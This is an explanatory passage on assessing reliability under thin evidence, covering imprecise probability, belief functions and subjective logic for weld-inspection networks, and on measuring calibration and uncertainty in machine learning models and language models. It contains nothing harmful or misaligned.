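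## Interval probabilities, belief functions and subjective logic

When evidence is thin, an assessor may be able to say only that her confidence is between 20% and 60%. Some statisticians and engineers think she should report that range instead of a single probability, and they have developed methods that take ranges as input and give ranges as output. The best known use sets of probability distributions, the belief functions of Dempster–Shafer theory, or a notation called subjective logic.

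### What a single prior leaves out

Critics usually object that a single prior makes having no evidence look the same as having evidence of even odds. Suppose nobody has tested one neural network that inspects welds, while another has caught 500 of 1,000 flaws. Starting from a uniform prior, an assessor gives each network a 50% chance of catching the next flaw, although she knows far more about the second.

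Bayesians reply that she should look at her whole distribution for the failure probability, not just its average. For the untested network, the distribution is flat from 0 to 1. For the other, 95% of the distribution lies between about 0.47 and 0.53. New evidence also changes the two distributions by different amounts. If each network catches the next ten flaws, her probability that it will catch the one after that rises to 92% for the untested network but only to 50.5% for the other.

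This answers the complaint as stated, but it doesn't settle which prior she should use. After 300 flawed welds without a miss, the uniform and Jeffreys priors still led to different conclusions about whether the network probably met its limit.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a pair of preferences that no single prior can explain. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "not red" than on "not blue". The first preference requires red to be more likely than blue, and the second requires the opposite. Putting a distribution over the urn's contents doesn't resolve this, because for a single draw it averages to one probability for each colour. Someone who gives blue a probability range from 0 to 2/3 can hold both preferences consistently by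 favouring known odds over unknown ones.

People disagree about whether the choices are sensible. According to the encyclopedia, Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people are applying a rule of thumb from real life, where whoever offers a bet may have rigged it. A plant that prefers inspectors with a known miss rate to an untested network is making a similar choice, perhaps for the same reasons, good or bad.

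### Sets of distributions

Imprecise probability represents a belief by a set of probability distributions. The encyclopedia compares the set to a committee in which each member holds one distribution. All the members update by Bayes' theorem when evidence arrives, and the lowest and highest probabilities they assign to an event form its interval.

In the simplest version for weld tests, the imprecise beta model, every member starts with a beta prior of the same strength $s$ but a different mean $t$, anywhere between 0 and 1. In the earlier notation, $a = st$ and $b = s(1-t)$. After $k$ misses in $n$ flawed welds, a member's probability that the network will miss the next one is $(k+st)/(n+s)$, so the committee's interval is

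$$\frac{k}{n+s} \;\le\; P(\text{next flaw missed}) \;\le\; \frac{k+s}{n+s}.$$

The strength works like a number of imaginary observations. The statistician Peter Walley, who proposed the general form of the model in 1996, suggested a strength of at most 2, according to *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (2022). With $s = 2$ the model gives these intervals:

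| Evidence | Lowest probability of a miss | Highest probability of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| 30 flawed welds, no misses | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 300 flawed welds, no misses | 0 | 0.0066 |
| 1,000 flawed welds, 500 misses | 0.499 | 0.501 |

Having no evidence now gives a very different result from having evidence of even odds. The figure of 0.0066 is an upper bound on the chance of missing the next flaw. It does not mean that the failure probability $p$ is 95% likely to be below 0.0066. After 300 welds, the committee still disagrees widely about whether $p$ is below 1 in 1,000. Its most pessimistic members give this a probability of 4%, while its most optimistic are almost certain of it. It takes about 4,740 welds without a miss for every member to be at least 95% sure, compared with 3,000 for the uniform prior alone.

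These figures depend on the strength, which somebody has to choose. After the same 300 welds, a strength of 1 gives an upper bound of 0.0033 and a strength of 10 gives 0.032. With a strength of 10, bringing every member to 95% would take about 15,700 welds. The objection that the strength is itself a prior is correct, because the model replaces a debatable prior with a number that is also open to debate.

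Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, show that the usual strength of 2 can be a bad choice. They consider a system with four redundant components and 36 recorded failures, of which 35 disabled one component and one disabled two. An analyst had expected 0.5% of failures to disable all four. With a strength of 2, the record reduces this to less than 0.03%, which they consider far too fast a drop because 36 failures is a small sample for such a rare event. They recommend a range of strengths, typically from 1 to 10, which gives 0.014% to 0.11% in this example. An analyst can choose the upper end of the range by asking how many single-component failures would halve her highest probability of a multiple failure.

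If the prior's strength is given as a range, the interval also widens when the evidence contradicts the prior. Suppose the weld assessor expects a miss rate between 0.1% and 1%, and gives this expectation a strength of between 100 and 1,000 welds. If she then sees 1 miss in 300 welds, her interval becomes 0.15% to 0.85%. If she sees 15 misses, it becomes 1.2% to 4.0%, much wider than before the test. With a fixed strength of 1,000, 15 misses would give an interval of 1.2% to 1.9%, which is no wider than the interval after 1 miss, so its width would not show the conflict.

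### Belief functions and Dempster's rule

Dempster–Shafer theory divides belief into portions, called masses, and allows a mass to rest on a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. An inspector looking at a blurred radiograph might put 0.7 on "flawed", 0.1 on "clear" and 0.2 on "either". Her belief in a flaw is the mass that implies one, and its plausibility is the mass compatible with one:

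$$\mathrm{Bel}(A) = \sum_{B \subseteq A} m(B), \qquad \mathrm{Pl}(A) = \sum_{B \cap A \neq \varnothing} m(B).$$

Here the belief is 0.7 and the plausibility is 0.9, which together act as an interval.

Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying their masses, discarding the combinations that contradict each other and scaling up the remainder. The result can be strange. Suppose one inspector puts 0.99 on a pore and 0.01 on a crack, while another puts 0.99 on lack of fusion and 0.01 on a crack. The combined mass on a crack is 1, so the flaw is treated as certain to be a crack, although both inspectors thought that very unlikely.

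Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, report the reply of Audun Jøsang, who developed subjective logic. He argues that the rule combines constraints on belief and gives sensible answers when people use it for that. On this reading, each inspector has completely ruled out the other's favourite, so a crack is the only possibility left. Calculation supports this reading. If each inspector moves 0.01 from her favourite to "any of these", the combined mass on a crack falls to 1.5%, with 49% each on a pore and lack of fusion. A Bayesian who multiplied the original probabilities would also conclude that it was a crack. Still, with those probabilities the rule discarded 99.99% of the combined mass before scaling up the rest, and anyone who uses it should first check how much it discards.

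### Opinions in subjective logic

Subjective logic describes what someone thinks of a statement with four numbers. Belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to 1, and the base rate is the probability she would give without any evidence. For the statement "the network will catch the next flaw", a test with $k$ misses in $n$ flawed welds gives

$$\text{belief} = \frac{n-k}{n+s}, \qquad \text{disbelief} = \frac{k}{n+s}, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{s}{n+s},$$

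where $s$ is again usually 2. The opinion corresponds to a beta distribution for the probability of a catch. Its first parameter is the number of catches plus $s$ times the base rate, and its second is the number of misses plus $s$ times one minus the base rate. The mean is the belief plus the base rate times the uncertainty.

| Flaws caught, no misses | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Mean with base rate ½ |
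|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.9375 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.969 |
| 300 | 0.9934 | 0 | 0.0066 | 0.997 |

The uncertainty in an opinion here is the width of the interval in the imprecise beta model, and the base rate selects one prior from that model's set of priors. A base rate of ½ selects the uniform prior. For a plain count of catches and misses, an opinion therefore adds only this choice of prior to the imprecise beta model.

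In subjective logic, "uncertainty" depends only on the number of tests, so 300 welds give 0.0066 whether the network caught all the flaws or half of them. It does not measure the chance that a safety claim is wrong. If the network catches all 300 flaws, the uncertainty is under 1%, yet an assessor with a uniform prior is 74% sure that the network misses more than 1 flaw in 1,000.

### Discounting a traffic-sign classifier

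Herd and Burton use subjective logic to assess how far a developer should trust a measured score. They trained a network to recognise German traffic signs and looked at its results on construction signs, which require an automated car to hand control back to its driver. The network recognised 470 of 480, or 98%. The resulting subjective logic opinion is 0.975 belief, 0.021 disbelief and 0.004 uncertainty. They advise assuming a recognition rate of 95.6%, the lower bound of the corresponding interval. They call it a 95% interval, but 95.6% is about the lower bound of a 99% interval, and that of a 95% interval would be near 96.2%.

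They then reduce their trust in the score because of other evidence. Trust discounting multiplies belief and disbelief by the degree of trust in their source and moves the remainder to uncertainty. Discounting for the slight inaccuracy in the network's stated confidence reduces the lower end to 94%. The next discount is for situations missing from the test data. If the data covered 90% of the specified combinations of conditions, the lower end would drop to about 70%.

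Herd and Burton conclude that single figures give too optimistic a view of performance. Their method can only produce a result in this direction, because trust discounting can only add uncertainty and the lower end of an interval is always below the measured score. They did not compare the 94% with the network's performance in use. The size of the discount is also a convention. The confidence errors roughly doubled the uncertainty, as halving the number of test signs would have done, but any signs that the network misread because of those errors were presumably already among the ten misses. Herd and Burton acknowledge that only further experiments can show how well such distributions capture the real statistical uncertainty.

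### Language models with a range of priors

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents HIP-LLM, a method that applies ordinary Bayesian updating to many priors at once. It groups tasks into domains such as coding, and uses results on one kind of coding task to inform the estimate for another. The assessor gives ranges for the prior's parameters, and the method produces a range of posterior distributions for the chance of success on the next task, or on the next several in a row.

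They tested it on four models from 2024 and 2025, using two coding and two reading benchmarks. GPT-4o answered 91% of yes/no reading questions correctly but only 55% of harder multiple-choice ones, so its estimated reliability at reading depended heavily on the assumed mix of the two question types. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%, so its estimate hardly changed with the mix.

In a simulation with a known success rate of 58.6%, using a range of priors widened the interval by about a tenth. After 1,900 simulated tasks, weighted by dataset size, HIP-LLM's 90% interval ran from 55.3% to 59.4%, while a standard model with one uniform prior gave 55.5% to 59.2%. Both intervals contained the true rate. When failures are this common, the data soon outweigh any reasonable prior, but when there are none, as in the weld test, the choice of prior can determine the result.

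Turning an assessor's beliefs into parameter ranges can also introduce priors that contradict those beliefs. In one worked example, the assessor thinks that average reliability is between 80% and 90%, and the method represents this by letting one parameter of a beta distribution vary from 8 to 18 and the other from 2 to 4. But parameters of 8 and 4 give a mean of 67%, which is outside her range.

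### Guarantees for each situation

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) keeps a separate opinion for each situation a system meets, such as rain at night, and updates it with data from operation. If the system cannot tell which situation it is in, the method splits the evidence between the possible ones. For example, if the system is 80% likely to be in one situation and 20% likely to be in another, a missed pedestrian counts as 0.8 of a failure in the first and 0.2 in the second.

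They tested the method on a detector of people and vehicles in street images, counting every person in the images as one trial.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Mean probability of detection | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.0833 |

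The overall figure does not show how poor the result is in fog. The results for the 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk already suggest a low detection rate, although Herd and colleagues treat this condition as a case for more testing because the uncertainty is high. If the 22 people are independent trials, a 95% interval for the detection rate is about 10% to 44%, well below the rate in clear weather. They may not be independent, since several people can appear in one image.

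When Herd and colleagues combine the situations into one opinion, the mean is still 0.653 but the uncertainty is 21 times that of the pooled count. They argue that pooling had concealed how little is known about the rare situations and about how often each situation occurs. However, an ordinary Bayesian model such as Popov's multivariate one also accounts for both kinds of ignorance. If it learns the detection rates and each situation's share from these same images, its overall uncertainty is almost exactly the same as the pooled count's. Most of the 21-fold increase therefore comes from subjective logic's rule for combining opinions. The combined opinion is as uncertain as if about 1,150 people had been seen instead of 24,650, which may be a sensible margin of caution but isn't a measured error.

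The separate estimates are the more useful result, and Popov's model can provide them without subjective logic. Herd and colleagues say that the underlying theory is not new and that their contribution is to build it into safety contracts for individual components. They also list three limits of the method: old evidence counts as much as new even if the detector's performance has drifted, the number of situations multiplies with every condition added, and the combined figure ignores situations nobody has defined.

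### Intervals that widen, and decisions

More evidence can widen a probability interval even when it doesn't contradict the earlier evidence. Suppose a network is right about 90% of radiographs of a certain kind. The plant asks for a second opinion from an inspector whose accuracy could be anywhere between 50% and 100%, and whose errors are independent of the network's. The probability that the network is right then changes from exactly 90% to a range, which is 90% to 100% if the inspector agrees with the network and 0% to 90% if the inspector disagrees.

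Philosophers call this dilation. *Demystifying Dilation* (Pedersen and Wheeler, 2014) describes it as an estimate becoming less precise "no matter how an experiment turns out". Critics consider it a defect of imprecise probability. The widening in the example seems reasonable, since the assessor doesn't know how reliable the second opinion is, but it causes a problem if she decides by the worst case. Her lowest probability was 90% before she asked, and it will be 90% or 0% afterwards, so she would rather not ask. A Bayesian who puts the inspector's accuracy at 75% on average would move to 96% or 75%, and would never expect asking to lead to a worse decision. Giving up intervals may not remove the problem entirely, because Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar losses of opinion arise in a much broader class of theories.

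An interval also doesn't determine a choice. With a single distribution, a plant can choose the option with the best average outcome, but a set of distributions gives each option a set of averages. The forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* explains a common rule called maximality, under which option A is preferred to option B only if A is better on average under every distribution in the set. Suppose the inspectors are known to miss 0.4% of flaws, and the network's probability of a miss lies between 0 and 0.66%. Maximality then permits either option, while a worst-case rule favours the inspectors. Subjective logic with a base rate of ½ favours the network, because it puts the network's probability of a miss at 0.33%, but that figure depends on a single prior.

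A puzzle from the philosopher Adam Elga shows that a permissive decision rule can let someone turn down a certain profit. One bet loses $10 if a weld is flawed and wins $15 if it is clear, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Yet maximality permits someone whose probability of a flaw ranges from 10% to 90% to refuse each bet as it is offered and end up with nothing. A regulator who uses intervals should therefore fix the decision rule before seeing the results, and apply it to all the decisions together instead of one weld at a time.

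### Compared with trying several priors

For simple counts, trying several beta priors in a Bayesian analysis is much the same calculation as using the imprecise beta model. Trying too few gives different results, since the uniform and Jeffreys priors cover only part of the range covered by the model's full set of priors. Salako and Muhammad's conservative Bayesian inference uses a wider set still, since it does not require the priors to be beta distributions.

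The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes someone who has a correct prior but cannot pin it down from someone whose evidence supports no single prior. Both might write down the same set of priors and report the same interval, but the first person's choices must fit at least one prior in the set. The usual choices about the urn fit none of them, so only the second person may make those choices. Subjective logic and Dempster–Shafer theory can also give different estimates when they combine sources, as in the 21-fold increase in CUBICS.

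With a few hundred welds and no misses, the assessor can avoid most of these disputes by stating how many more flawed welds each prior would require. The plant would have to find about 1,740 more to bring every prior in the strength-2 set, not just the uniform one, to 95%, and it can decide whether that agreement is worth the effort.

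## Measuring a system's uncertainty about its own outputs

The assessor's priors and intervals all concern the failure probability $p$. An inspector who works alongside the network instead needs to know which films to re-examine, because she has time for perhaps one in five. The network's scores can help her choose only if answers with low scores are wrong more often than answers with high scores. She can treat a score as the probability that an answer is right only if it matches how often answers with that score are right.

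### Calibration and the Brier score

A network is calibrated if, among all the answers that receive a score of $s$, a fraction $s$ are right:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{score} = s) = s.$$

To test this, researchers usually sort the answers into bins by score and compute the expected calibration error,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \bar{s}_b - a_b \rvert,$$

where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $n$ answers, $\bar{s}_b$ is their average score and $a_b$ is the fraction that are right. The Brier score needs no bins. It averages the squared gap between each score $s_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

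$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i - y_i)^2.$$

If an answer has a true chance $c$ of being right, a score of $s$ costs on average

$$c(1-s)^2 + (1-c)s^2 = (s-c)^2 + c(1-c),$$

which is lowest when $s = c$. The Brier score therefore comes with an exact guarantee: nobody can expect to do better by giving any score other than the true probability. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

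Suppose three flaw detectors are each right on 90% of films.

| Scores the detector gives | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on every film | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 on every film | 0.09 | 0.098 |
| 1.0 on the 80% of films it always gets right, 0.5 on the rest | 0 | 0.05 |

Both detectors are perfectly calibrated, but only the one with mixed scores helps the inspector. All its errors are among the 20% of films it scores 0.5, which she has time to check. The other detector gives every film 0.9, so its scores can't help her choose which films to check.

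Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, separate the two properties with a formula from weather forecasting. If all the answers in a bin share one score, and $a$ is the overall accuracy, then

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\bar{s}_b - a_b)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(a_b - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + a(1-a).$$

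Resolution measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. All three detectors have $a(1-a) = 0.09$. Miscalibration adds 0.0081 for the detector that always gives 0.99, and resolution subtracts 0.04 for the one with mixed scores. The ECE does not measure resolution.

Calibration also doesn't mean failures are rare. If 1 weld in 100 has a flaw, a program that answers "clear" with a score of 0.99 for every weld is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.0099, but it misses every flaw. Both scores describe its answers over all welds, whereas $p$ describes only its answers on the flawed ones.

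An average can also hide poor calibration in a subgroup. Suppose a detector that always gives a confidence score of 0.9 is right on 95% of films of thin plate and 70% of films of thick plate. If thin plate makes up 80% of the films, the detector is right 90% of the time and its ECE is zero, although its scores for thick plate are far too high. If the share of thick plate then doubles, accuracy drops to 85% while the scores stay at 0.9.

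Confidence scores also do not remove the need for long tests. Checking that a score of 0.999 is justified takes about 3,000 error-free answers, the same number needed to establish the assessor's limit.

### Answering only when confident

In selective prediction, the system answers only if its score reaches a threshold $t$, and otherwise passes the case to a person. Two quantities describe the result:

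$$\text{coverage} = P(s \ge t), \qquad \text{selective error} = P(\text{wrong} \mid s \ge t).$$

With a threshold of 0.9, the detector with mixed scores answers 80% of cases and makes no errors. The detector that always gives 0.9 either answers everything, with 10% errors, or answers nothing. (Many benchmarks treat an abstention as a wrong answer, which discourages developers from building systems that abstain.)

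A test can put an upper limit on the selective error, which the threshold alone cannot do. If the plant fixes the threshold in advance and then sees 299 accepted answers without an error, it can be 95% confident that the selective error is below 1%, provided that the test films are a random sample from real use. If it tries ten thresholds on the same films and picks the one that looks best, it needs 528 accepted answers without an error, because a simple correction divides the permitted 5% chance of a false conclusion among the ten. These figures don't cover the films passed to the inspector, and films that are hard for the network may well be hard for her too.

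Researchers often use the AUROC to compare scores without choosing a threshold. It is the area under a curve that plots correct acceptances against false ones. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. If ties count as half, the detector with mixed scores has an AUROC of 0.94, and each detector with constant scores has 0.5, the same as guessing. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure calibration.

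### Sets of answers with a guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The commonest version starts with $n$ calibration cases whose right answers are known and which the network did not see in training. For each case it computes a strangeness $r_i$, for example 1 minus the score the network gave to the right answer. To allow an error rate of $\alpha$, it sorts these values and takes as its cut-off $\hat{r}$ the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest. The set for a new case $x$ contains every answer that is no stranger than the cut-off:

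$$C(x) = \{\, y : r(x,y) \le \hat{r} \,\}.$$

For a weld the set may be "clear", "flawed" or both, and the inspector would look at the films with both. (The set can also be empty, and she would look at those films too.) The guarantee is

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{the set contains the right answer}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1},$$

where the upper limit assumes no ties. The proof needs only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new case is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the order of strangeness, so its chance of falling within the cut-off is at least $1-\alpha$.

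The proof does not require a good network. With a poor one, the sets still contain the right answer 90% of the time, but many contain both answers and so are of no use to the inspector.

The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets that the plant might have drawn. With 99 calibration films, the actual coverage will usually lie between about 83% and 95%. The industry target in ONR's sandbox report, a 90% probability of detection at 95% confidence, is stricter because it limits the risk of an unlucky draw. The plant can meet it with 29 flawed welds by flagging every weld whose score for "flawed" is at least as high as the lowest among the 29. On average this catches 29 in 30 similar flaws, and with 95% confidence it catches at least 90%. For a limit of 1 miss in 1,000, the average guarantee requires 999 flawed welds. For 95% confidence, the plant needs as many flawed welds as an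 ordinary test would, whatever limit it sets, so conformal prediction does not make up for a shortage of flaws. It sets the threshold for flagging welds, and a lower threshold causes more false alarms.

The guarantee applies to thin and thick plate combined, so 95% coverage on one and 70% on the other can satisfy it. Calibrating each separately gives a guarantee for each, if the plant has enough films of both. A new scanner or a retrained network breaks exchangeability without any warning in the output, and the plant then has to calibrate again with new films. Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, object that conformal prediction basically models aleatoric uncertainty, the part due to chance. This is a good reason not to treat a small prediction set as a sign that the network has learned this kind of weld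 well, but it does not affect the coverage guarantee.

### Splitting uncertainty among several networks

A score of 0.5 might mean that the film is ambiguous, or that the network has seen too few films like it. To tell these apart, developers often train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and compare their outputs. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is

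$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

It is 1 bit at $q = 0.5$ and 0 when $q$ is 0 or 1. If $N$ networks give probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_N$ of a flaw, with average $\bar{q}$, then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar{q})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i H(q_i)}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{H(\bar{q}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i H(q_i)}_{\text{mutual information}}.$$

Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing which network is correct would reduce uncertainty about the answer. Researchers commonly call the expected entropy "aleatoric" and the mutual information "epistemic".

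| Outputs of four networks | Total | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

If all four networks give 0.5, the plant might take a sharper radiograph, but if some give 0 and others give 1, training on more films of the same kind might bring them into agreement.

Critics doubt that the aleatoric and epistemic parts measure what they are named for. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, identified several incoherencies, including that the epistemic part is not largest under complete ignorance. For example, figures in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* convert to an epistemic part of 0.28 bits when the networks' outputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, compared with 1 bit when half of the networks give 0 and half give 1.

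*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* makes the broader criticism that people want the aleatoric part to measure the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, but expected entropy is only the current networks' estimate of that uncertainty. In simulations with very simple models, the estimate was poor when data were scarce, which is when someone would most want to know whether to collect more.

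Disagreement between networks may also reflect the training procedure. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* examines two extremes. In one, training drives all the networks to the same answer. In the paper's experiments, their disagreement shrank by three orders of magnitude while the true epistemic term did not change. In the other, the networks fit their training data exactly, and their disagreement is noise left over from their random starting points. The size of this noise depends on a training setting.

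The problem is partly arithmetical. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, show that a small group of confident networks cannot produce every combination of the two parts. Suppose three networks give a flaw a probability of 0 and a fourth gives it 0.01. All the uncertainty comes from the fourth network's slightly different estimate, yet the expected entropy is 0.020 bits and the mutual information, the epistemic part, is only 0.005 bits. Christensen and colleagues prove that, when there are two possible answers, no other outputs of four networks with the same total uncertainty have a larger epistemic part. Larger networks tend to be more confident, and in the paper's experiments on images the epistemic share fell to about 20% for the largest. Adding networks to the group raises the share.

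One proposed remedy is to measure uncertainty by variance instead of entropy. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses variance because it avoids the incoherencies that Wimmer and colleagues found. For a single film, the total uncertainty is $\bar{q}(1-\bar{q})$ and the epistemic part is the variance of the networks' outputs, just as the part from ignorance was the variance of the assessor's belief for systems A and B. However, variance doesn't solve the problem with the confident networks. With outputs of 0, 0, 0 and 0.01, the epistemic share is under 1%, compared with 20% when measured by entropy.

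According to *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Sale and colleagues answered in 2026 that the faults lie in particular formulas, not in the distinction itself. They treat the distinction as relative to the model, as Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen do. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* derives the entropy split from a logarithmic penalty for wrong predictions and the variance split from a squared one, and concludes that the choice of penalty determines which split to use. It also adds a third term, the distance between the networks' average and reality, which nobody can compute without the right answers.

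Mutual information also has a practical defence. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) acknowledges its drawbacks but uses it because it has worked for choosing which examples to label next and for detecting errors and unfamiliar inputs. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* offers an explanation. In its simulations, mutual information was a better estimate of how much the model would learn from the next observation than of how much it would learn from unlimited data, and only the next few observations matter when choosing what to label. The plant could therefore reasonably use mutual information to rank films for labelling, but it should not report the figure as the share of its uncertainty that more data would remove.

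### Confidence estimates for language models

A language model produces text, so there are more ways to get a score from it. A user can ask the model to state its confidence. A program can sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they agree, often after grouping answers that mean the same thing. Someone with access to the model's internals can read the probability it assigned to its answer, or train a simple classifier, called a probe, on its internal activity.

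ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested stated confidence on 15 commercial models with 200 private multiple-choice questions, each with four options. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, five models did worse than random guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105.

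ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also rewards accuracy and sorting. Claude Opus 4.6, which they call the best calibrated, was underconfident on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, and attaching that figure to every answer would have given it a Brier score of 0.143. The volunteer was right about 70% of the time, for which the equivalent score is 0.21. (The paper's figures for the four types average 66%, which gives 0.22.) The volunteer's confidence therefore did more to separate right answers from wrong ones than the model's did, although one person is a very small sample.

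Ghosh and colleagues compared three kinds of signal on the same 842 questions. The small Qwen2.5 models they used answered only 28% of them correctly.

| Signal | ECE, 15 bins | ECE, 10 bins | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal probe | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.070 | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

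Stated confidence is the best signal by ECE and agreement is the worst, but the Brier score reverses the order because agreement has twice the resolution. Stated confidence got its low ECE in much the same way as the detector that always gives 0.9, by staying near the average accuracy after recalibration. It never rose above 50% in nine of the ten groups of questions. ECE also depends on the number of bins, and using 10 instead of 15 nearly closes the gap between stated confidence and the probe.

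Stated confidence also depended on how the researchers asked for it. They asked for a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 2. The correlations between the three measures were at most 0.25, and one was slightly negative. Answering has a higher expected score than passing under this scoring only if the chance of being right is above two thirds, yet the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

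Ghosh and colleagues trained probes on a model's internal activations to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether its sampled answers would disagree. On 9 of 11 sets of factual questions, the probe at the earliest layer where one worked did no better than a classifier given only the words of the question. Such a probe may be detecting which questions look hard and nothing about what the model has stored.

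Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared 24 methods that need no access to a model's internals, using four models and four sets of questions. No method was best in every condition, but those that combined several signals did well in most. One of these, DiNCo, asks for the model's confidence in rival answers as well as in its own. If the model gives 90% to its answer and 90% to another that contradicts it, DiNCo lowers its confidence in the first to about 50%, then averages that figure with the agreement between sampled answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that prompting alone does not reliably remove overconfidence, but that combining stated confidence with sampling can help.

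### Errors by automated judges

All these comparisons depend on deciding which answers are right. This is easy for multiple-choice questions and harder for free text, where many wordings are acceptable. Wang and Zhang used another language model, GPT-5.1, to judge the answers to three of their four sets of questions.

In October 2026, Ilia and Aziz examined 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Of these, 61 relied on automated judges, and only 14 of those 61 checked the judge against people. Ilia and Aziz then had people mark four small models' answers to 300 questions. They ranked seven uncertainty methods by AUROC, first using the human marks and then using marks from various automated judges.

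The methods that scored best when humans graded the answers lost the most when automated judges graded them. For one Llama model on trivia questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.92 with human grading. It fell by 0.11 on average with good automated judges and by 0.22 with mediocre ones, and the larger drop moved it from first place to about fourth. The scores of poor methods fell little and sometimes rose. For a Qwen model, the method in last place rose almost to the top with the worst judges.

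Even random errors by a judge lower the measured AUROC. If a judge mislabels a random 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and there are equal numbers of each, an AUROC of 0.92 falls to 0.84 and one of 0.58 to 0.56. But such errors would on average leave the methods in the same order, so the changes of order suggest that the judges' errors are related to the confidence scores. Ilia and Aziz find such patterns when they plot the errors against the scores. Chance probably contributes too, since each setting had only 100 answers and the method that comes first among seven tends to owe some of its lead to luck. However, Ilia and Aziz saw similar patterns when they repeatedly resampled the questions.

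A judge that agreed well with people overall could still rank the methods badly, so Ilia and Aziz recommend checking the ranking itself against a modest number of human marks. Ghosh and colleagues checked their automated marking against a person's, and the two agreed on 195 of 200 answers. If a comparison lacks such a check, small differences between the leading methods deserve little weight.

### Unfamiliar inputs

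Confidence scores are least reliable when the inputs change, which is when they are most useful. Manchingal and colleagues show two photographs, of a pelican and a pug, from a collection chosen to mislead image classifiers. A standard network labelled one a jeweller's loupe with 87% confidence and the other a swing with 95%. A network that uses sets of probabilities to represent its lack of knowledge also got both wrong, but with confidences of 4% and 33%. Two hand-picked pictures are weak evidence, but in the same paper's tests on a standard set of small images, networks of this type detected unfamiliar pictures better than Bayesian networks and ordinary ensembles did. The paper advocates this type of network, however.

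Christensen and colleagues trained networks on seven of ten image categories and used the other three as unfamiliar inputs. The aleatoric part of the networks' uncertainty often detected unfamiliar images better than the epistemic part, although the epistemic part should be better at this. Larger networks detected these images better even though a smaller share of their uncertainty was epistemic, so a small epistemic share does not by itself show that detection will fail.

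There is less evidence about language models. Wang and Zhang tuned their methods, and Ghosh and colleagues their probes, on questions from the same datasets they used for testing, so their results don't show how the scores would behave on unfamiliar questions. In *ConfidenceBench*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from books, but slightly underconfident on questions that nobody could answer without having been there. Its average calibration would therefore change with the mix of questions, even if each question were of a familiar type.

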